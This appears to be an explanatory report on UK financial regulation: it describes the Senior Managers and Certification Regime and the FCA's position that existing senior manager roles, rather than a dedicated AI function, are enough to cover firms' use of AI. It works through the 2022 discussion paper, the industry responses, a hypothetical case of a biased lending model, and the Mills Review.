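# The UK Financial Conduct Authority and senior manager accountability for AI

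## How the Senior Managers Regime works and what regulators asked about AI in 2022

The Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SMCR, also written SM&CR) is a set of rules that makes people in UK financial firms personally accountable for parts of their firm's business. Two regulators run it. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates how firms treat customers and behave in markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises the soundness of banks, insurers and large investment firms. When a firm breaks a rule, the regulators can take action against the firm and also against the senior manager in whose area it happened.

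Firms now use artificial intelligence in many of those areas. In October 2022 the FCA, the PRA and the Bank of England asked whether AI needed its own senior manager responsibility. Most of the industry said no, and the FCA holds that existing responsibilities are enough. In late 2026 people still argue mostly about the standard of care, meaning the "reasonable steps" that a senior manager must take over an AI system. That standard comes from legislation that Parliament wrote to address a different problem.

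### The crisis and the statute

The Senior Managers Regime was a response to the banking crisis of 2008. Several large British banks failed or needed public money, and hardly any of the people who had run them faced a penalty. The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards concluded in 2013 that senior bankers had escaped blame by claiming ignorance or pointing to collective decisions. If a whole committee had approved something, a regulator struggled to show that any one member was at fault. Parliament responded by requiring firms to set out in writing, in advance, who was responsible for what.

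Much of the regime's detail went into the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 (FSMA), the main statute for the sector, which the regulators could not change by themselves. According to HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026), this seemed necessary when confidence in the oversight of the industry was low. The regime started in 2016 and was extended to the rest of the sector in stages by 2019, according to the FCA's *Senior Managers & Certification Regime Review* (2026).

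### From the job to the penalty

The Senior Managers Regime is built around roles called Senior Management Functions (SMFs), which the regulators define and number. Anyone who holds one is legally a senior manager. SMF1, for example, is the chief executive. Two others come up often in discussions of AI. SMF24, the Chief Operations function, normally covers a firm's technology, and SMF4, the Chief Risk function, covers its overall risk controls.

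Before putting someone into an SMF, a firm must assess whether the candidate is fit and proper and then get the regulator's approval. The regulator has three months to decide. In April 2026 the FCA reported that it had met that deadline for 99.7% of applications and had decided 94.7% within two months, the shorter limit the government wants to put into law. A stand-in can cover a sudden vacancy without approval for 12 weeks. Until April 2026 the firm had to get approval within that time. Now it only has to apply within that time, and the candidate can carry on until the regulator decides.

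A Prescribed Responsibility is a specific duty from a list that the regulators keep, such as countering the risk that criminals use the firm for financial crime. A firm must allocate each one that applies to it to one of its senior managers, who should be the most senior employee or officer managing the area in question. The AI debate depends on the difference between an SMF and a Prescribed Responsibility. A new SMF for AI would create a post whose holder the regulators vet, whereas a new Prescribed Responsibility for AI would add a duty to somebody who already has a post.

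The firm then records what each senior manager is accountable for in a Statement of Responsibilities, and the regulators hold a copy. Firms used to send in every change as it occurred. Since April 2026 they have had up to six months to do so, and if there were several changes they need to send only the latest version. They must still keep the full record themselves. A firm could therefore move oversight of an AI system from one executive to another and the regulator might not learn of it for six months, though an investigator could later reconstruct the change from the firm's records.

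The Certification Regime covers staff below the senior managers whose roles could do significant harm to the firm or its customers. The firm, not the regulator, certifies every year that each person is fit and proper. The Conduct Rules set basic standards of behaviour for nearly everyone at the firm except ancillary staff such as cleaners and caterers. Senior managers must follow four more rules. They must take reasonable steps to control their part of the business effectively, to make sure it complies with regulation, and to delegate only to suitable people whom they then oversee. They must also disclose anything the regulators would reasonably expect to be told.

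Under the duty of responsibility, the FCA or the PRA can act against a senior manager if the firm has broken a regulatory requirement, the breach fell in that manager's area, and the manager did not do what could reasonably be expected of someone in that position to prevent or stop it. The Bank of England, the PRA and the FCA described this duty in *DP5/22* (2022), their joint discussion paper on AI, which the FCA numbers DP22/4.

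The regulator has to prove all of this, including that the manager did not take reasonable steps. Originally, under the 2013 Act, once the regulator had shown a breach in a manager's area, the manager was liable unless he or she could satisfy the regulator that the steps taken were reasonable. Parliament dropped that rule in 2016. Managers still have good reason to keep evidence, because a manager with no record of having questioned anything has little to set against the regulator's case. The regulators' guidance on reasonable steps also covers how firms and managers can document them.

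The regulator can also act against a senior manager for breaching the Conduct Rules, without having to show that the firm broke a rule. The possible sanctions are the same in both cases. Under FSMA, the regulators can impose an unlimited fine, publish a censure, or suspend or restrict a manager's approval for up to two years. They can also withdraw the approval or ban a person they judge unfit from all regulated work. A senior manager of a bank commits a criminal offence, with a maximum sentence of seven years in prison, if a decision causes the bank to fail, the manager knowingly ran that risk, and their conduct fell far below a reasonable standard.

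### Which firms have an SMF24 and an SMF4

Banks and insurers are dual-regulated, meaning they answer to both the PRA and the FCA. Firms that answer only to the FCA fall into three tiers. Enhanced firms are the largest or most complex, judged mostly by financial measures such as assets under management. Core firms are the standard tier, and limited scope firms have the fewest requirements.

The Bank of England and its co-authors write that SMF24 and SMF4 "apply to" dual-regulated banks and insurers and to enhanced firms. The two functions do not apply to core or limited scope firms. "Apply to" is looser than "must appoint", and the sensible reading is that anyone who does either job in a firm they cover needs approval for it. A small bank where nobody does it as a distinct job does not have to create the role.

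A second rule also applies only to dual-regulated and enhanced firms, not to core or limited scope firms. They must make sure that one or more senior managers have overall responsibility for every activity, business area and management function. If no other role fits, the person responsible can hold SMF18, the "other overall responsibility" function. The FCA expects that person to be the most senior individual reporting to the governing body.

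A mortgage broker or small asset manager in the core tier can use AI heavily without having a Chief Operations function (SMF24) or a Chief Risk function. The duty of responsibility still applies to its senior managers, who are typically the chief executive, any other executive directors and the people in charge of compliance and anti-money-laundering, but none of their approved roles explicitly covers technology. The law firm Hogan Lovells called this a potential gap, since such firms might not meet the regulators' future expectations on AI governance. Most FCA-only firms are in the two lower tiers, so the SMF24 is responsible for AI at the big institutions but not at most firms.

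The FCA also raised certain thresholds for enhanced status by 30% from 10 July 2026, to catch up with inflation, and will review them every five years. Some respondents wanted a 50% increase. Others wanted thresholds based on risk and complexity, which might have brought a small firm with a complex AI system into the enhanced tier. The FCA kept financial measures because they are simple and clear.

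### What DP5/22 said and asked

The discussion paper appeared on 11 October 2022, with replies due by 10 February 2023. It followed the AI Public-Private Forum, a group of experts from finance, technology companies and academia that the Bank of England and the FCA had convened for a year from October 2020. The forum had reported that private firms wanted regulators to have a role in the safe adoption of AI. It had also warned that senior managers and boards might not understand the technology well enough to oversee it. In response to that warning, the regulators suggested that they could ask about AI when interviewing candidates for senior manager roles.

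The paper states that "there is at present no dedicated SMF for AI". The SMF24 is responsible for technology systems and the SMF4 for risk controls. The regulators reasoned that any use of AI in a larger firm's activities or business areas already falls within some senior manager's responsibilities, because these firms must have a senior manager over every one of them. Responsibility for AI could rest with one manager or several, and the right choice might depend on the firm's structure, its risk profile and where it used AI.

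The regulators did look at firmer models. The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), the global body of securities regulators, had advised its members to consider requiring designated senior managers to oversee AI from development through to monitoring. It also wanted a suitably senior and skilled person to sign off the first deployment and any substantial update. DP5/22 describes this advice without committing to it. The paper also raises the possibility of a certification function for AI, one level below the senior managers. This would be modelled on an existing function for trading algorithms, which covers the people who approve an algorithm's deployment or amendment and those who monitor its compliance.

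Later accounts most often quote paragraph 4.56, in which the regulators raised the question of "a dedicated SMF and/or a Prescribed Responsibility" for AI. They leaned slightly against the idea, observing that AI was arguably not yet important or widespread enough in firms to justify the change. In its favour, they cited the forum's finding that firms were uncertain how to split responsibility for AI and wanted more guidance.

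The formal question was narrower and covered only a Prescribed Responsibility. Question 13 asked, "Could creating a new Prescribed Responsibility for AI to be allocated to a Senior ..." It mentioned an SMF only as the holder of the new responsibility, and none of the numbered questions was about creating a new SMF. Question 12 came closest, since it invited views on whether firms' existing governance structures were sufficient and how they might change, and a respondent could have proposed a new SMF there.

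The two options are easy to confuse. Hogan Lovells, for example, wrote that the paper "specifically requests feedback" on a dedicated SMF and/or a new Prescribed Responsibility, which matches paragraph 4.56 but not question 13. The difference matters because a firm that answered no to question 13 was rejecting an extra duty for an existing manager. It was not necessarily commenting on a new, vetted post, although it would probably have objected to that larger change too.

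In Question 14, on the standard of care, the regulators asked, "Would further guidance on how to interpret the 'reasonable steps' element of the SM ..." They asked because the existing guidance does not mention autonomous decision-making technology, which was less common at the time of the cases it grew out of. That guidance is in two PRA supervisory statements and in the part of the FCA's manual on deciding whether to take enforcement action. The regulators named reasonable steps as one of the subjects most in need of discussion, and suggested working out what they might be at each stage of an AI system's life, from testing before launch to putting right any harm afterwards.

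### The regime in late 2026

While the AI question remained open, the government announced a review of the whole regime in December 2022. In July 2025 the Treasury and both regulators consulted on changes, with the shared aim of halving the regime's regulatory burden. The first phase, which needed no new law, produced the April and July 2026 changes to stand-ins, Statements of Responsibilities and thresholds. The second depends on legislation, which is in the Financial Services and Markets Bill, according to the law firm HFW's briefing *Key update on SM&CR reforms* (2026).

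On 22 October 2026 the FCA and the PRA published their second-phase proposals. EconoTimes' *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People* (2026) reports that these would end formal certification and, for some SMFs at dual-regulated and enhanced firms, replace prior approval with notification. The firm would vet the candidate itself and notify the regulator, and the person would still be a senior manager under the same duty of responsibility and Conduct Rules. The FCA estimates the changes would save £229.9 million a year, about 53% of what firms spend on complying with the regime, but concedes that regulators could have less information and fewer ways to prevent problems. In Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples*, lawyers warned that notification could let unsuitable people into senior roles.

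For AI, the proposals would keep the penalties but weaken some of the checks that come before them. If a function moves to notification, the regulator loses the routine approval interview, where it might have asked the candidate about AI, though the Treasury wants regulators to be able to insist on approval at particular firms. The proposals would also remove the statutory scheme that the AI certification function discussed in 2022 was meant to join. Regulators could still create a new SMF for AI, since the Treasury concluded that they can already change the number of functions without an Act of Parliament, but they would be doing so while trying to reduce the number of approvals. Some respondents to the Treasury's consultation warned that cutting functions too far could leave gaps in accountability, especially in complex firms.

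The second phase is not yet law, and the legislation was still a bill when Salem and Borley (2026) wrote about it on 4 November in *The parliamentary bill that could speed up the FCA*. Responses to the regulators are due by 22 January 2027. The FCA expects to publish final rules in the first half of that year and bring them in during the second half, if Parliament passes the legislation in time. The Lloyd's Market Association, which represents insurers in the Lloyd's of London market, wants the changes made faster, according to Recamara (2026) in *FCA proposes scrapping Certification Regime in SM&CR overhaul*.

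## Arguments for and against a dedicated senior manager for AI

The discussion paper drew 54 responses, which the regulators summarised in October 2023 in a joint feedback statement, the Bank of England's *FS2/23* (FS23/6 at the FCA). Most respondents opposed a new Prescribed Responsibility for AI, though some wanted one.

The regulators did not name any respondents in their summary. Several trade bodies published their own responses, so the case against a dedicated senior manager is on record in some detail. The supporters are still anonymous, and the regulators summarised their reasons in one short paragraph. A fair account of the supporters' case therefore also has to draw on the AI Public-Private Forum, whose members debated much the same question in 2021.

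### The case for one accountable person

Naming one senior manager for AI in advance would leave much less room for dispute over who is responsible when a system fails. For example, a bank might buy a credit-scoring system that the data team prepares records for, the technology department installs, the risk department tests, and the lending business uses to accept or refuse applicants. The bank later discovers that the system has been wrongly refusing people from certain groups. The head of technology can say that the software ran as designed, the chief risk officer that it passed the tests, and the head of lending that neither of them reported a problem. All three could be right. Before the regulator can use the duty of responsibility, it has to show whose area the breach fell in, and the three managers will disagree about that.

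Parliament created the regime to deal with this kind of shared blame, and AI plausibly makes the problem worse. In the Bank of England's *AI Public-Private Forum final report* (2022), forum members observed that AI systems cut across several existing governance functions, which makes it hard to draw clear lines of accountability. Several respondents to the discussion paper asked the regulators to clarify where accountability for the results of AI sits within a firm, which suggests that the existing arrangements do not make it obvious.

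According to the Bank of England and the FCA, supporters argued that a Prescribed Responsibility would create an incentive for meaningful accountability. A manager who knows the regulator will come to them first has good reason to find out which AI systems the firm runs and to delay a launch that looks unsafe. Two respondents added that this manager could be a single point of contact for regulators. This is a smaller benefit, but it would save supervisors from having to ask each business line of a large bank how it uses AI and then combine the answers.

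The other argument for a dedicated role is that recruiting one senior person who understands AI may be quicker than training a whole executive committee. Dave Ramsden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, told the forum that most firms' boards were short of people who understood technology, according to the Bank's *Minutes of the Artificial Intelligence Public-Private Forum* (2021). The International Regulatory Strategy Group (IRSG), a joint venture between the City of London Corporation and the industry body TheCityUK, opposed a dedicated role but agreed in its *International Regulatory Strategy Group response to BoE / FCA DP5/22* that there could be a knowledge gap at board level.

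But this argument supports a new SMF much more than a new Prescribed Responsibility. The regulators could reject an SMF candidate who knew too little about AI, but giving a Prescribed Responsibility to a manager already in post would not in itself improve that manager's understanding. Respondents to question 13 were therefore judging a Prescribed Responsibility, which would do less to increase expertise.

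### What the AI Public-Private Forum suggested

*AI governance for financial services firms* (2021), a briefing by the law firm Simmons & Simmons on the forum's October 2021 meeting, advised firms to consider whether their use of AI was mature enough, and the candidate skilled enough, to justify giving one senior manager overall responsibility for AI. The forum itself did not recommend this. The briefing lists the law firm's suggested actions in a separate column from its account of the forum's discussion.

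According to the minutes of that meeting, members agreed that each firm should have a central body to set standards for AI. They disagreed on whether one senior manager should be responsible for this or several, such as the chief data officer and the head of model risk. They also did not agree that a firm which chose one manager would need a Chief AI Officer, because some of the standards would apply to more than AI. A rule about being open with customers, for example, should cover every automated decision, including those made without AI.

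In its final report, the forum left both options open by allowing "one or more senior managers" to hold overall responsibility. It thought no single approach was likely to suit every firm. One possibility was a council drawn from compliance, audit, data and other teams, chaired by an executive covered by the Senior Managers Regime.

Members did agree that the central body would set the standards and that the business areas using AI would answer for its results. For example, a chief investment officer would be responsible for investment decisions the firm made with AI. A dedicated senior manager would therefore not take over everyone else's responsibility for AI, although many of the later objections assume otherwise.

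### Why most respondents said no

The most common objection was that firms use AI in too many places for one person to be accountable for it. UK Finance (2023), which represents more than 300 banking and finance firms, called AI "a means to an end" and said that many people were already accountable for its risks. For example, a fraud detection system and a mortgage pricing system can both use AI but fail in unrelated ways. UK Finance thought that responsibility would be clearer if firms assigned it by type of risk rather than by technology.

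A senior manager for AI might not control all the systems they are accountable for. The Institute and Faculty of Actuaries (IFoA, 2023) pointed out that an insurer might use AI in sales, marketing, claims, underwriting and pricing, and doubted that any one manager would have authority over all of these. The manager could face a personal fine over a system that another executive had bought and was refusing to switch off. Two respondents thought that the job would probably go to the SMF24 and overburden that person. These problems are serious for a role with wide responsibility and little power, but less so if the manager can veto a launch, which a firm could allow when it creates the role.

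Many respondents also wanted the people who use an AI system to remain accountable for it. UK Finance called this a core feature of the regime and said that a single AI owner would undermine it. The IRSG, for example, wanted the senior manager in charge of the trading business to oversee AI that drives trading decisions. A head of trading who thinks that AI is somebody else's job will ask fewer questions about it. But this objection holds only if the new responsibility replaces the old ones, and it need not. One senior manager already has a Prescribed Responsibility for countering financial crime, and the heads of the firm's businesses must still take reasonable steps to keep their own areas within the rules.

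UK Finance said it opposed a new SMF because firms differ from one another. The IRSG, which opposed both a new SMF and a Prescribed Responsibility, added that some firms might not use AI while others used it heavily. The Association for Financial Markets in Europe (AFME), which represents banks and brokers in wholesale markets, reported in its *Consultation Response DP5/22* (2023) that some firms had set up AI committees and others had extended their existing technology and data committees. These differences are a reason against making every firm create the same post. They are a much weaker reason against a Prescribed Responsibility, since each firm would choose which of its managers received it and the regulators could exempt firms that had no use for it.

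Some respondents objected in principle to a rule about one technology. AFME noted that the current Prescribed Responsibilities cover obligations such as overseeing risk and compliance, and do not mention particular technologies. techUK, the technology industry's trade body, argued that the same rules apply whether a human or a machine makes a decision, so individuals should have no additional responsibilities. The objection to technology-specific rules is not decisive, because the regulators already have a certification function for trading algorithms.

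The practical objection is harder to answer. A manager who can be fined for AI failures needs to know what counts as AI, and most respondents did not want a regulatory definition. The IRSG showed how a broad definition could cover too much. The Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, defines AI as computer systems doing tasks that traditionally required human intelligence, which, read literally, includes cash machines. AFME similarly argued against a certification function for AI because it thought the function would cover many people whom firms would struggle to identify.

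Several respondents thought a new responsibility was unnecessary because existing Prescribed Responsibilities already covered AI, or because firms could mention AI in existing senior managers' Statements of Responsibilities. Mentioning it there would meet much of the supporters' case. But the IRSG said it might not always be appropriate to mention AI expressly in these statements, because manual processes can matter just as much. A firm that took this view would have no document identifying who was responsible for AI. An investigator would have to infer this from broader job descriptions, which is easy for a trading system on a trading desk but much harder for a general-purpose assistant that every department uses.

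The IRSG also doubted that firms could find suitable people for the role, which it compared to an "AI czar", because the job might not fit the skills of the available candidates. Supporters see the same shortage of expertise as the reason to create the post.

### The precedent of model risk

Many banks already have a senior manager responsible for models, a role similar to a dedicated senior manager for AI. The PRA's supervisory statement *Model risk management principles for banks* (SS1/23, 2023) sets out how the PRA expects banks to control the risk of relying on faulty or misused models. Under the statement, a bank should choose the SMF holder or holders best placed to take overall responsibility for its model risk framework. They should be the most senior people responsible for the risks that the bank's models create, and the bank should record this in their Statements of Responsibilities.

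The PRA defines a model as a quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical techniques to turn input data into output. The output can be qualitative, such as text, so the definition covers a lot of AI. The framework requires the bank to keep an inventory of its models, rank them by importance and complexity, and have independent staff test them. The senior manager's duties may include setting the policies, assigning roles, making sure the testing happens, and acting quickly if the overall risk threatens to exceed the board's limit.

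Even with this senior manager in place, the owners, developers and users of individual models remain responsible for building and using them within the framework. The PRA clarified this after its consultation, according to PwC's *PRA confirms model risk principles for banks*. It described the role as additional and complementary to other senior managers' responsibilities, and confirmed that a firm could appoint more than one person. The PRA wants the role because it expects stronger individual accountability to make senior managers and boards more engaged, according to its *Overview of the principles*. Supporters of a dedicated senior manager for AI make a similar argument.

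The PRA's model risk principles, which put a senior manager in charge of the overall framework, address several objections to an AI role. A large bank's models, like its AI, are scattered across the business, so the PRA separated responsibility for the framework from responsibility for each model. Firms can also fit the role to their own structure. Respondents to the AI discussion paper considered the principles sufficient for the model risks of AI, although they wanted some points strengthened or clarified. UK Finance expected that the senior manager for model risk "might often take a leading role" on AI. If a framework led by a senior manager already handles much of AI, it is hard to believe that nobody could sensibly oversee AI across a bank.

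The precedent supports a milder approach than either option in the discussion paper, though. The PRA did not create a new SMF or Prescribed Responsibility for model risk. It asked banks to give the job to an existing senior manager and record the assignment. The regulators could set the same expectation for AI, but they did not offer respondents that choice in question 13.

Many firms also fall outside SS1/23. It applies to banks, building societies and larger investment firms that use their own models to calculate how much capital they must hold, according to JD Supra's *The UK's Model Risk Management*. Financial Institutions News notes that it does not apply to credit unions, insurers or reinsurers. The insurer in the IFoA's example and a consumer lender regulated only by the FCA therefore need not have a senior manager for model risk.

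Even in a bank covered by the principles, model risk is only part of the problem. The PRA wrote them to protect the safety and soundness of banks, and a model that is sound for the bank can still harm its customers. For example, a pricing model might accurately pick out the customers least likely to complain about a higher price. The forum warned that model risk practices might not fully cover harm to consumers. It also thought model risk teams could not realistically be expert in everything that can go wrong with AI, and suggested sharing the work with the data, cyber security, IT and compliance teams.

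A dedicated AI role would therefore add least at the large banks, where a senior manager already oversees the framework that governs much of their AI. It would add more at insurers and FCA-only firms. The precedent is some evidence that the role can work at these firms, but smaller firms would find it harder to fill.

### How much weight the responses can bear

FS2/23 gives only an outline of what respondents thought. The Bank of England and the FCA used their own judgement to sort the comments into themes, and did not report how many respondents took each view on question 13. Not everyone answered every question, so "most respondents" could mean most of 54 or most of a much smaller number. The regulators also said that the statement contained no policy proposals and did not signal what they would do next, so the majority against a new responsibility was not a regulatory decision.

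Many respondents also had a stake in the result. Industry bodies sent almost a quarter of the responses and banks another fifth, and their own or their members' senior managers would have had the new duty. Their objections may still be right, since they know best how AI projects run inside a bank, and the problem of defining AI would exist whoever raised it. But senior managers have a reason to dislike a rule that makes personal penalties more likely, even if the rule would work. The IFoA, a professional body, had less at stake, although some actuaries are senior managers at insurers. It objected more mildly, saying only that giving the responsibility to one person "may not be straightforward".

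The responses were also not all independent of one another. UK Finance and the IRSG both wrote that it was not "realistic to have a single individual responsible for all 'AI risks'", and their next arguments are closely parallel. Trade bodies often share members and drafts, so the overlap is not sinister, but it means the two responses are not separate assessments. Conversely, UK Finance's single response spoke for hundreds of firms, so counting it as one may understate how widely its view was held.

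The Financial Services Consumer Panel (2023), which advises the FCA on consumers' interests, took no direct position on a dedicated role. It chose not to answer the set questions and wrote instead about the risks of AI for consumers in general.

The responses are also old enough that the IRSG described GPT-4 as OpenAI's next language model. Respondents were mostly thinking about systems that score, price or detect something for a particular department, and such systems usually have an obvious owner. The argument that each business line can answer for its own AI is easier to make for those systems than for general-purpose ones that work across departments.

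### Where respondents disagreed about guidance

On question 14, by contrast, most respondents said that further guidance on "reasonable steps" for AI would be helpful if it was practical, and three stressed that the regulators should develop it with the industry. Others did not want further guidance, and three of them feared that it would duplicate or confuse the existing guidance.

Two of the largest trade bodies were in the minority. UK Finance acknowledged there was little regulatory material on what reasonable steps are, but thought common-sense tests such as acting with integrity and delegating properly were enough and should apply to AI as to anything else. AFME said guidance was not required, given that it did not support a new Prescribed Responsibility. That does not follow, because senior managers are already liable for AI in their areas and need to know the standard whether or not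 the regulators create a new responsibility. If anything, they need guidance more without a dedicated role, because the standard then has to work for managers who are not specialists.

The other two trade bodies were less definite. techUK answered questions 12, 13 and 14 together and did not say whether it wanted guidance on reasonable steps, though it asked for guidance on deploying AI safely. The IRSG was open to guidance on the risks of systems that act autonomously or change as they run, but not to detailed expectations for AI in general.

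The IFoA wanted guidance on reasonable steps if the regulators could provide it. It also suggested guidelines for senior managers as an alternative to a Prescribed Responsibility, particularly because AI was changing quickly. A majority of the unnamed respondents opposed the new responsibility, and a majority asked for guidance. Many of them were therefore probably content, similarly, to leave AI with the managers who already had it, provided the regulators explained what those managers would have to do.

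## Why the FCA says existing responsibilities are enough

The FCA agreed with the majority that AI does not need a new senior manager responsibility. Since April 2024 it has held that firms' existing senior manager roles are enough, and it has repeated this on its website, to MPs and in response to a review that its board commissioned.

### How the position developed

The FCA's *AI Update* of April 2024 followed a government paper with five principles for regulating AI, one of which was accountability and governance. The FCA listed its existing rules under each principle. On accountability, it said it had asked in 2022 about a dedicated senior manager for AI, and that respondents thought existing governance structures were sufficient. This reading was slightly generous, because the 2022 question (question 13) was only about a Prescribed Responsibility.

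The FCA then repeated the argument from DP5/22 that any use of AI at a bank, insurer or enhanced firm already falls within some senior manager's responsibilities. This argument had been background to an open question in 2022, but by 2024 the FCA was using it to answer that question.

The FCA had less guidance for core and limited scope firms. It pointed out that their senior managers must still have Statements of Responsibilities and follow the Conduct Rules. However, neither requirement specifies who should oversee AI at a small firm.

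In September 2025 the FCA said more bluntly on its website, "We do not plan to introduce extra regulations for AI." The statement was still there a year later. The FCA said it would instead rely on frameworks including the SMCR and the Consumer Duty, its rule that firms must act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard quotes nearly the same words from the FCA's written evidence to the Treasury Committee, the House of Commons committee that scrutinises financial regulation.

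The FCA gave its most direct answer on a new role at a Treasury Committee hearing in October 2025 (*Oral evidence*, 2025). John Grady MP asked whether the FCA was minded to create a senior management function for AI. David Geale, its executive director of payments and digital finance, replied that he was "not sure that needs a new senior manager function", since the existing framework would cover it. He had said earlier that firms were moving cautiously because "somebody is on the hook". The chair suggested that this meant the chief executive and the chief risk officer. Geale said it could also be the head of the business unit, depending on where the firm used the AI.

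Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, told the same hearing that she would not rule out a future need for AI regulation. The committee concluded in January 2026 that the regulators were not doing enough.

### Why the FCA does not want a rule about AI

The FCA regulates activities such as lending and giving advice, and its rules seldom require or forbid a particular technology. On this view, a manager who runs a lending business answers for its loan decisions whether a person, a spreadsheet or a neural network makes them. Many of the risks are also familiar. Geale's example was reliance on outside suppliers, which firms had before AI and which the FCA already has ways to handle.

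The principle is harder to apply to a general-purpose assistant. The SMF24 would probably be accountable for the assistant as a technology system, and the head of claims for the claims it helped with, but the two would have to work out who checks what.

The FCA also argues that detailed rules would date too quickly. Rusu said that a few years ago a regulator might have decided to keep AI out of lending decisions, but the FCA has since seen many cases in which AI left customers better off. In *The Mills Review*, a study of AI in retail finance for the FCA's board, Mills (2026) counted more than 20 new frontier models in the months after he started work in late 2025. A rule about how to test or explain a particular kind of model could easily have been out of date before firms finished complying with it.

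But this is mainly an argument against technical rules, and a dedicated AI role would not be one. A Prescribed Responsibility to oversee the firm's use of AI would make just as much sense after 20 new models had been released, although the FCA could reasonably worry that the definition of AI might need updating.

The FCA also argues that its existing rules cover the harm. The Consumer Duty requires firms to avoid causing foreseeable harm and to take account of customers' different needs. At least once a year, a firm's board must review evidence of whether customers are getting good outcomes, and make a plan if they are not. Geale said he would not expect FCA supervisors to examine a model's code. They would ask what the firm designed a product to do, what happened to customers and what controls the firm had. They could ask these questions about a chatbot as easily as about a human adviser.

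There is little evidence yet of how this works for AI. Geale told the Treasury Committee that the FCA had taken enforcement action against a firm in the high-cost, short-term credit market that did not adequately understand what its algorithm was doing. The case shows that the FCA can act when a firm cannot explain its own system, but Geale said it did not necessarily involve AI, and he did not mention a penalty for any senior manager. He also said he was not aware of the FCA ever telling a firm that its management was not capable of overseeing its AI.

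He also credited the regime with making firms cautious. It probably helps, since a manager who might be banned has a reason to wait for better tests. Mills adds that a firm in a technological race might treat fines as a cost of doing business, which is harder for an individual who is personally accountable. But firms have other reasons for caution, and Tom Mutton of the Bank of England told the same hearing that businesses were well aware a flawed system could damage their reputations and profits.

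### A lender that refuses the wrong customers

Suppose a large bank buys a credit model from a technology company and uses it to decide personal loan applications. The supplier trained the model mostly on people with steady salaries, so it treats a gap in earnings as a sign that somebody will not repay. As a result, the bank refuses many people who have been ill or cared for a relative, including many who could afford the loan, and nobody there notices for eight months.

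The bank cannot pass the blame to the supplier. The FCA says a firm remains responsible for complying with the rules when it uses AI, and Mills confirms that this includes models from outside suppliers. But the FCA must first show that the bank broke a rule, and refusing a loan does not in itself break one. The FCA accepts that when firms use AI to assess risk, some customers will do worse than others, and some may be unable to get a product at all.

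The bank's model treated one group worse without a good reason. The Consumer Duty requires firms to act in good faith towards their customers. Under the FCA's guidance, a firm whose AI embeds bias might not be doing so unless it can objectively justify the difference in outcomes. In separate guidance on vulnerable customers, the FCA asks firms to consider these customers at every stage from design to review, and to check for unintended harm. The bank refused people who could afford to repay and never checked for harm, so the FCA would have a strong case against it.

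The senior manager with overall responsibility for lending would be the first to face questions, because refusing loans is part of lending. That manager relied on the model and could have asked which applicants it was rejecting. The SMF24 would have to answer if the fault lay in how the bank installed or updated the system, for example if the supplier changed the model in the third month and the technology team released the new version without telling anyone. The SMF4 would face questions about testing, because a biased model could have passed if the risk team only measured how well it predicted missed payments and did not compare refusals between groups.

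The head of compliance, also a senior manager, would need to explain why the bank's monitoring missed eight months of complaints. The chief executive is responsible for how the others divide the work, and would probably have seen the board's annual report on customer outcomes. If that report had no data on refused applicants, the chief executive should have asked why. Addleshaw Goddard notes more generally that many people may be involved in an AI tool, from its approval to its continuing performance.

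Suppose a consumer lender with 40 staff, in the FCA's core tier, buys the same model. Its senior managers are the chief executive, a director who runs lending and a head of compliance. The head of technology, who is not a senior manager, chose the model. The firm has no SMF24 or SMF4 to ask about installation or testing, so those questions go to the director or the chief executive, depending on their Statements of Responsibilities.

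Those statements might not mention technology, since the overall responsibility rule does not apply to core firms. The FCA would have to argue that choosing a model to make loan decisions is part of running a lending business, which it could probably do easily. The head of compliance would face the same questions about monitoring as at the bank.

The responsible person at the small lender is therefore fairly easy to identify, but has fewer resources and less leverage over suppliers. Mills notes that smaller firms may face higher relative costs for testing, assurance and managing suppliers. The FCA is also concerned that large technology companies could offer financial firms terms on a "take-it-or-leave-it" basis. The chief executive of a 40-person lender is unlikely to get such a supplier to explain how it trained its model. But the lender has its own records of the people it refused, and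 could have found the pattern in them without knowing how the model worked internally.

### Whether shared responsibility leaves nobody responsible

Five senior managers at the bank could face questions about one model, which is what worries supporters of a dedicated role. The FCA replies that sharing the work does not remove anyone's responsibility. Geale told MPs that somebody has to be accountable for a firm's activities, "including the deployment of the technology", and that "the buck stops with an individual". The FCA can also take action against several managers over the same failure, each for their own part in it.

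The consultancy Grant Thornton expects this kind of sharing to be normal. According to *Mills Review*, its briefing on the Mills report, most if not all senior managers will have some oversight of AI, and their Statements of Responsibilities must set this out clearly. If the bank's statements had done so, its managers would find it much harder to blame one another.

The FCA is right that somebody at the bank is accountable. The head of lending cannot claim that loan decisions belonged to another department. But to penalise the head of lending under the duty of responsibility, the FCA must also prove that they did not take reasonable steps, which can be harder when several teams share the work. The head of lending relied on tests by a competent risk team. The risk team ran the tests that the bank's policy required, and the technology team installed what it was given. If the FCA accepted all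 three accounts, it might be unable to penalise any of the three.

That would not always be a bad result. Parliament did not make senior managers liable for every failure, and people who took proper care should not lose their careers because a model went wrong. The bank would still be liable, and the applicants could complain to it and then to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which can award compensation. The result is much worse if each manager took care only within their own department and nobody checked how the departments' work fitted together.

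A dedicated AI manager would have to meet the same standard of reasonable steps, so creating the role would not guarantee that anyone was liable. It would, however, make one person responsible for the gaps between departments, which now fall to a chief executive with many other duties. The objection is therefore fairly strong for a large bank and weak for the small lender, which has only three senior managers. This is awkward for the FCA, because the roles it cites in its reply, the SMF24 and the SMF4, exist mainly at the larger firms, where responsibility is most spread out.

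### What the Mills Review concluded

The FCA's board asked Sheldon Mills, one of its executive directors, to examine how AI could change retail financial services by 2030. His report came out on 6 July 2026 and drew on 140 written submissions. It makes recommendations to the board and is not FCA policy.

Mills concluded that the Senior Managers Regime should stay. He wrote that its foundations were sound and that no firm had argued for changing its model of accountability. Firms would be unlikely to ask for a stricter model, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, but it suggests that they do not find the present one unworkable. Ashley Alder, the FCA's chair, welcomed the report and said in the FCA's announcement that relying on the regime and the Consumer Duty had been critical to keeping pace with change.

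Mills was less confident about the future. He describes five levels of autonomy, defined by what is left for a person to do:

- At level 1 the person is an operator who uses AI as a tool.
- At level 2 the person is a collaborator who works alongside it.
- At level 3, which he calls consultant, the AI recommends and the person decides.
- At level 4 the person is an approver who authorises actions that the AI has prepared.
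- At level 5 the person is an observer, who monitors the AI while it acts within set limits.

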